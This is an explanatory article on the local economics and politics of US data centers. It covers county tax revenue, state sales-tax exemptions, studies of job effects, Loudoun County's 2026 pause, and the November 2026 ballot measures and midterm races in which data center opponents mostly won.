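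Oracle's breakdown shows that only about $1.6 billion of the company's $4.7 billion would be taxes or payments in place of taxes, though Weissert and Montoya Bryan described the full amount as taxes.

| What Oracle counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sales taxes during construction | 3 years | $600 million |
| Sales taxes during operation | 17 years | $680 million |
| Payments in place of property tax | 30 years | $360 million |
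| Job training and community programs | Not given | $6.9 million |
| Other estimated economic activity | 3 years of construction, 17 of operation | About $3.07 billion |

The last row comes from an economic model that estimates how spending spreads to other businesses. Such models usually assume that every new job adds to total employment, although some of the workers would have had other jobs anyway. Oracle's forecasts also assume that the project gets its air permit and gas pipeline.

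The state would receive most of the sales tax. The county and its schools would get about $730 million over 30 years, including $200 million during construction. Once the complex is running, they would receive about $22 million a year, or roughly $100 per resident. The money would help in a county where one child in four lives in poverty and some settlements lack paved roads and sewers.

Project Jupiter's developer pays Doña Ana County $12 million a year, far less than the property tax would have been. The county used an industrial revenue bond, which in this case lets the developer avoid property tax in return for the payments. The full tax "would be in the billions", according to WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. Stack Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Investing in Doña Ana's Future* (2025) says that the developer pays for the whole project and the county takes on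 no debt. The commissioners may have believed that the project would go elsewhere without the deal. If they were right, the county gained $12 million a year and gave up nothing, but if Oracle and its partners needed this site, it could have asked for much more.

Loudoun County gains much more from expensive data center equipment than Doña Ana County does because Loudoun taxes the computers every year, while Doña Ana accepted a fixed payment that doesn't rise with their value.

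### What happened in counties that got data centers

Companies tend to build data centers where the economy is already growing, so a county that gets one would probably have gained some jobs anyway. Researchers have tried different ways to separate a data center's effect on local employment from that growth.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then cancelled it. Bahar and Wright found that data-processing employment rose by 56% over the first decade and telecommunications employment by 43%, but in a typical county that meant only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, while home prices rose by 2 to 5%, which helps owners and hurts buyers. In a May 2026 version with about half as many data centers, they had also found that total private employment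 rose by 4 to 5%. The updated summary does not repeat that finding, so it may have depended on which data centers they included.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found larger average gains, with employment rising by about 3.5% and wages by 5% after a data center opened, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. The employment gains were in metropolitan counties, which already had the contractors, suppliers and engineers that data centers use. Rural counties had a small drop in unemployment but no measurable growth in jobs or businesses. Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, so the average gain is a poor guide to what most new host counties can expect.

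The most favorable study is *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026). It predicted where data centers would grow from two older facts about each county: its distance from long-distance fiber lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. It combined these with the growth of data centers in other countries, which no single American county could have caused. Where these factors brought more data center business, counties also gained jobs, businesses and income between 1995 and 2020. But a county with good fiber connections and many graduates might have prospered in those years for other reasons, such as the growth of the internet. Alvarez and colleagues, like the Georgia Tech researchers, also found that local electricity prices rose.

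Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* found that each data center opened in Texas came with about 195 more jobs in commercial building construction, but no statistically significant increase in jobs across the information sector. New data center jobs seemed to replace other information jobs in the same county. Hicks suspects that some of the same people were doing similar work under a new industry label.

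Together, the studies support the claim that data centers create some technical and construction jobs. Their findings differ on whether the wider county gains, and the evidence of a gain is weakest in rural areas. The studies mostly cover data centers from before the AI boom. A much larger AI campus may employ more people, as Oracle expects, but nobody has yet measured its effect over a decade.

### How a county can gain while its state loses

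State governments often waive the sales tax on the same equipment that brings a county large tax revenue, so the county comes out ahead while people throughout the state share the loss. If a company buys $1 billion of servers in a state that waives a 5% sales tax, the state forgoes $50 million. A county with Loudoun's tax rate could still collect up to $41.5 million in the first year, and less in later years as the servers lose value.

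Those losses have grown quickly. Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, cites a projected loss of $2.5 billion in Georgia in fiscal 2026, according to AutoInformed. Texas expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but it cost more than $1 billion. Brookings puts Virginia's loss at $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, while Good Jobs First, which includes local losses, puts it at nearly $2 billion. In Ohio, the cost almost tripled in a year to $1.6 billion, and Governor Mike DeWine stopped accepting new applicants. Fourteen states with such exemptions do not publish full annual figures.

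Local governments can lose sales tax too. In Georgia, state exemptions will cost them an estimated $1.1 billion in 2026, and a host county's share of that loss reduces its net gain from property tax. Some local governments also waive property tax. In Oregon, four technology companies avoided $616 million in property tax between 2016 and 2025.

The net gain from a large deal can be hard to calculate. Louisiana's economic development agency expects Meta's data center there to generate $1.3 billion in construction wages and almost $1 billion in taxes within five years. The tax breaks are worth $3.3 billion, according to *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion* (Angelo, 2026). These figures may cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other may not give the state's net gain or loss.

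An exemption costs the state revenue only if the company would have come anyway. The Georgia review estimated that 70% of the state's data centers would exist without the exemption. If that share also holds for the 2026 projection of $2.5 billion, about $1.75 billion will go to projects that didn't need it. Brookings found that incentives amounted to only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, whose owners care more about power, land and fiber. Incentives are a much larger share of investment for data centers that rent space to other businesses, and those centers bring fewer jobs.

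Jared Walczak of the National Taxpayers Union argues in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026) that exempting servers from sales tax should not be called a subsidy. A sales tax is supposed to fall on what consumers buy, so nearly every state exempts factory machinery. Walczak argues that servers are production equipment too, and that states treat their exemption as a special incentive only because of a historical accident. If a state taxes a grocery chain's computing, part of the tax ends up in the price of food, even where groceries are tax-free. Virginia adopted its exemption after losing projects to North Carolina and other states.

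This is a good argument for treating data centers and factories alike, but it doesn't make the exemption affordable, and a state that gave data centers the same terms as factories could no longer demand jobs or investment in return. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue that places with large sites and access to the grid now have more bargaining power. They say the usual deals bring short-term construction jobs and revenue but little lasting benefit.

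### Why Loudoun paused despite the money

Loudoun has gained more from data centers than almost any other county, yet on November 17, 2026, its supervisors voted to pause new applications. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that the pause lasts 10 months, while Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports that it lasts 12 months and also covers electrical substations.

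Supervisor Juli Briskman, who proposed it, told News From The States (*Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes*, 2026) that the money had fully funded the schools, added millions to the housing fund and paid for a $16 million crisis center. But she said residents were "not seeing a balance" between those benefits and the effects of so many data centers. They complained about noise, rising utility costs and the loss of land for housing. More revenue does little for residents kept awake by noise, and a county with well-funded schools has less reason to accept another data center.

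Briskman also thinks the county has become too reliant on one industry. Computers lose value quickly, so tax revenue can fall if companies stop replacing them. Loudoun created a reserve fund in 2023 to cover this risk, with a target of 10% of its annual data center revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. A full fund would cover a 10% drop for one year, but not a long decline. The county is also spending more of the revenue on construction projects it would otherwise have borrowed for, which is safer than spending it on salaries because salaries recur every year.

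The pause gives officials time to finish new zoning standards, due in spring 2027. They ended by-right approval in 2025 but exempted 23 unbuilt centers. Briskman and another supervisor wanted the board to hold hearings and vote on those too. Developers may challenge the pause in court. The county attorney warned in July that Virginia allows moratoriums only in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

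Loudoun's existing data centers will keep paying taxes during the pause, so the county can limit new ones without giving up the revenue it already has. A town with no data centers has no such revenue to keep. A long halt would still be difficult for Loudoun, because data centers supplied 69% of the local tax growth in its 2027 budget. Without that growth, the supervisors would eventually have to slow spending or raise homeowners' taxes.

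## What happened when voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, two weeks before Loudoun County paused new applications, voters in 10 states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and opponents won all but one. The same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, often after promising to restrict data centers. The local results are direct evidence of what those voters think about data centers, but the races for office are harder to interpret because people had many other reasons to vote for a Democrat.

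### Why the counts differ

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 ballot measures on data centers and found that opponents of the centers won 40. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, in 18 communities. In *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for the progressive media organization More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) counted 47 measures. Lundry (2026), who had built a website to track the results, also counted 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*.

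Four of the six extra measures are in Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and Bonatesta lists three. Lundry also lists ten advisory votes to Bonatesta's nine, which may account for a fifth. Maine's government doesn't report the results of local questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), so anyone counting them has to ask each town and can easily miss one. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a third total, 45, from Fortune. All three totals include only one win for data center supporters.

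More Perfect Union's article is less reliable on the details. It calls all 47 measures moratoriums, although most were something else, and it reports both that all but one passed and that 44 did. It also puts support for restrictions at 77% of all votes, but in Lundry's figures 77% is the median result, which gives a village as much weight as a city. Of the roughly 260,000 people who voted, 73% chose the more restrictive side.

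### What the ballots asked

Bonatesta's 41 measures asked several different kinds of question.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban most data centers, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Pause data centers for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Add zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Passed |
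| Advise officials against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advise officials in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Allow a particular site or project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Defeated |
| Require more review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Opponents needed a "yes" vote in 27 of the contests they won and a "no" vote in the other 13, so a habit of voting yes, or of voting no on anything unfamiliar, can't explain the results.

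Support for the restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes, 79% in votes on particular projects, 78% for complete bans and 74% for moratoriums, according to Lundry. Moratoriums got less support than complete bans even though they are milder. This may have more to do with the places than with the measures, because all the moratoriums were in Maine and none of the complete bans were.

Wording also had some effect. Restrictions averaged 76% of the vote when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. Only nine measures left the words out, and one of them was the North Dakota measure that failed badly. The other eight averaged about 69%, so much of the apparent effect comes from a single town.

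### The exception in Harwood

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people 10 miles from Fargo, rejected proposed review rules for large projects by 325 to 105. The rules would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved such a project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

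The headline overstates what Harwood decided. The city council had already rezoned 320 acres for a data center in September 2025. The measure would not have affected that project, and it would have applied to other large businesses as well. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed it, said it was not simply a vote on data centers and that the requirements would have been too expensive for a small city. Residents who disliked the data center could still have opposed the measure for those reasons.

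Supporters had a different explanation. Mike Swartz said the speed of the original project had "blindsided" residents. Members of the local group Voices of Harwood said a campaign against the measure played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Both explanations could be right, since a measure is easier to campaign against when it is technical and its costs fall on the town.

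### Most votes grew out of an existing dispute

In February 2026, the council in Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four on the ballot. Lundry writes that the developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn each rezoning. In Piqua, voters banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

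Other measures also followed specific proposals. Janesville, Wisconsin, was considering an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus on the site of an old General Motors plant, Ballotpedia reported. Voters there decided that any project on the site costing more than $450 million would need their approval. Near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a company had proposed a gas plant that would sell power to a data center next door. Angela Huffman, whose farm is about 10 miles away, read about it in the newspaper in June.

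Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mahoney, so the towns that voted were mostly ones where residents were already angry and organized enough to gather signatures. Residents who faced no proposed data center, or were happy with the one they had, would have had little reason to hold a vote. The 73% total is therefore a poor estimate of how the whole country would vote.

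There are two reasons not to discount the results too heavily. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modeled on a proposed statewide ban, some of them perhaps as a precaution. The measures were also on the same ballot as races for Congress, so people who had never attended a zoning hearing voted on them too.

Opponents' wins at the ballot box didn't always stop construction. Organizers in Trenton, Ohio, hope their ban, which passed 80% to 20%, will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. The ban probably won't affect a four-building campus already under construction nearby, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Ashville's voters rejected the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX after construction had begun.

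### Republicans must have voted for many of the restrictions

Ballots are secret, so no town can report how its Republicans voted on a measure. But if the Republican share of the vote and the share for a restriction add up to more than 100%, some people must have voted for both, provided the same people answered both questions. Suppose 65% of a town's voters chose a Republican and 75% supported a restriction. Those shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of voters did both, which is about 62% of those who chose a Republican.

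In the median contest, 23% of voters sided with data centers. If Republicans made up more than 46% of the town's voters, then fewer than half of Republicans sided with data centers, even if every supporter was a Republican.

The table applies this to three Republican areas, using Trump's share of each county's 2024 vote, rounded to the nearest five points.

| Place | Voted against data centers | Trump's share of the county in 2024 | Minimum share of Trump voters who voted against data centers |
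|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | 88% | 65% | 82% |
| Wilmington, Ohio (Clinton County) | 80% | 75% | 73% |
| Piqua, Ohio (Miami County) | 67% | 70% | 52% |

Morgan County is the strongest evidence because the whole county voted on the measure. Wilmington may be less Republican than the countryside around it, but even if Trump won only half of the city's vote, the minimum would still be 60%. Piqua is weaker evidence because the minimum falls below half if Trump's share in the city was less than two-thirds. All three figures are approximate because different people voted in 2024 and 2026.

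Democratic areas voted the same way. When Lundry wrote, 83% of voters in Alhambra, a city of 80,000 in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, had voted to lock in a ban on data centers.

The majorities were therefore cross-partisan, at least in the towns that voted. Some conservatives welcomed this. *Voters Revolt Against AI Data Centers, Rebuking Trump's Technocratic Agenda* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in a right-wing magazine, presented the results as a defeat for the president's AI policy. Vote counts don't show whether the voters also worked together. Nick Owens, an attorney with Conserve Ohio, which helped write many of the Ohio measures, described people "putting partisan differences aside and uniting", according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). Owens was describing a campaign he helped organize, but he also saw the petition drives up close.

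### The races for governor and senator

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate statewide moratorium. Clayton Tucker, who had shared a stage with Sid Miller in Matagorda County, became the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986. Tucker told the Associated Press that the pledge to fight data centers was critical and that ranchers everywhere worried about water. In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has promised a "pause" on construction, according to Focal News' *Ohio Voters Reject Data Center Expansion at the Ballot Box* (2026). Democrats also won the governor's races in Ohio, Nevada and Iowa.

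ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report, put spending on television ads that mentioned data centers at more than $380 million. Democrats outspent Republicans by over three to one. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger rules and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The 32 almost certainly include some Republicans, since only two winners were not among them.

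Data centers were most prominent in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, as the Republican campaign committee had feared in August. One of Brown's ads accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Focal News reported that the strategy lost Brown some support from unions that wanted the construction jobs.

The South Carolina result was more surprising. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, defeated Senator Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline" that portrayed Graham as more interested in Trump's data centers than in the cost of living. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Graham had received $4.5 million in AI money. Ads like these combine data centers, Trump, prices and campaign donors, so it's unclear from the result which of them persuaded voters.

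Several Republicans who had distanced themselves from data centers lost too:

- Abbott had stopped final grid approvals for large data centers.
- Husted had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate.
- Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for senator in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium.
- Tom Tiffany lost the race for governor of Wisconsin after campaigning against "Data Center David Crowley".

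Democrats also won New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, the seat of Jeff Van Drew, who with Josh Riley had introduced the stricter House bill on electricity costs. Opposing data centers was not enough to save a Republican in a bad year for the party. Voters may have doubted that these Republicans were sincere, especially if their opposition was recent. They may also have cared more about prices or Trump.

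Tiffany's campaign still affected policy. Crowley had opposed any moratorium, but under pressure from Tiffany came to support both a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

### Did supporting AI cost Republicans their seats?

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 ("booster"). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters, and concluded that lawmakers with the records most favorable to AI were most likely to lose.

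The conclusion doesn't follow unless boosters were less common among the Republicans who won, and Newsweek doesn't report what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If the share were 80%, a random group of 15 would include 13 or more boosters about 40% of the time. If it were 60%, that would happen only about 3% of the time, and the finding would be much harder to attribute to chance. Losing incumbents also aren't a random group, since most of them come from closely divided districts.

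The Senate figures suggest the opposite. Two of the five defeated Republican senators (40%) had booster scores. Newsweek reports 60%, apparently because it also counts Graham, who received a lot of AI money but isn't on its list of boosters.

Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reported an analysis by Humans First of Republican counties where companies had proposed or built data centers. The election was so lopsided that a swing away from Republicans in those counties would be expected even without data centers. Attributing the swing to data centers would require evidence that similar counties without them swung less.

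The Democratic victory was so large that any single cause is hard to isolate. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that by November 6, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. They also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, many in places with no data center dispute.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Whalen reported. But the Associated Press wrote that data center regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, because voters can consider an issue a major factor without ranking it among their top issues. The exit poll also combined data centers with AI, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about jobs or chatbots.

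Lundry, who followed the local measures closely, thought the November vote "wasn't an AI election" but one about affordability, in which data centers were the visible part of the problem. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, similarly judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

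The most reasonable reading of the evidence so far is that data centers gave Democrats a local example to use when they talked about high bills and corporate influence, which could have changed the result in a close race. Ohio and South Carolina are the most likely places for this to have happened, but nobody has yet separated the effect of data centers from everything else that hurt Republicans there.

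### Politicians divide by party more than voters do

Newsweek's scorecard is more useful for comparing the parties. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on the other four subjects it rated: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the average Republican lawmaker leaned toward data centers while most Republican voters didn't want one nearby. Democratic lawmakers and voters were both skeptical. This is good evidence that politicians disagree about data centers along party lines more than voters do. It also helps explain why a Republican town can ban data centers while its representative in Congress votes to build them faster.

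Part of the gap comes from comparing different questions. Members of Congress vote on national policy, and Republican voters in the ITIF poll also tended to favor more AI data centers nationally. The scorecard draws on past votes and statements, so it may not reflect positions that politicians changed during the campaign. The parties could still agree on a narrow bill, as the House vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act showed.

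### What states and Congress have done since

Most of the winners don't take office until January, so governments had made few new rules by early December. Loudoun's pause and Joan Huffman's bill to repeal Texas's tax exemptions were among the first steps. Slade and colleagues cite an estimate that the new governors who favor moratoriums could threaten 41% of US data centers awaiting construction.

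How much those governors can do depends on their legislatures. Democrats will control the whole state government in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Wisconsin, Crowley is considering rules on disclosure, community support and electricity costs. In Pennsylvania, Governor Shapiro's standards for data centers will have a better chance of becoming law. In Texas, Democrats won the state House but not the Senate. Hinojosa may be able to halt new grid approvals by directing regulators, as Abbott did, but stopping construction already under way would probably require a law, which Republican senators could block.

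In Ohio, Conserve Ohio wants legislators to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. Republicans still hold both chambers, so the group is also working toward a constitutional amendment in 2027 that would ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more. It needed 413,488 valid signatures to reach the 2026 ballot, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Ohio sets the requirement at 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Record turnout in November therefore raised the number of signatures the group will need next time (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

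Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expects the winners to pursue the moratoriums they promised. He warned that host communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

A national moratorium remains unlikely. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had campaigned for one, about 9% of the House and Senate combined. Democrats will be six votes short of the 60 they usually need to pass a bill in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override a Trump veto. Local votes will continue. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote in December on bonds for two data center projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.
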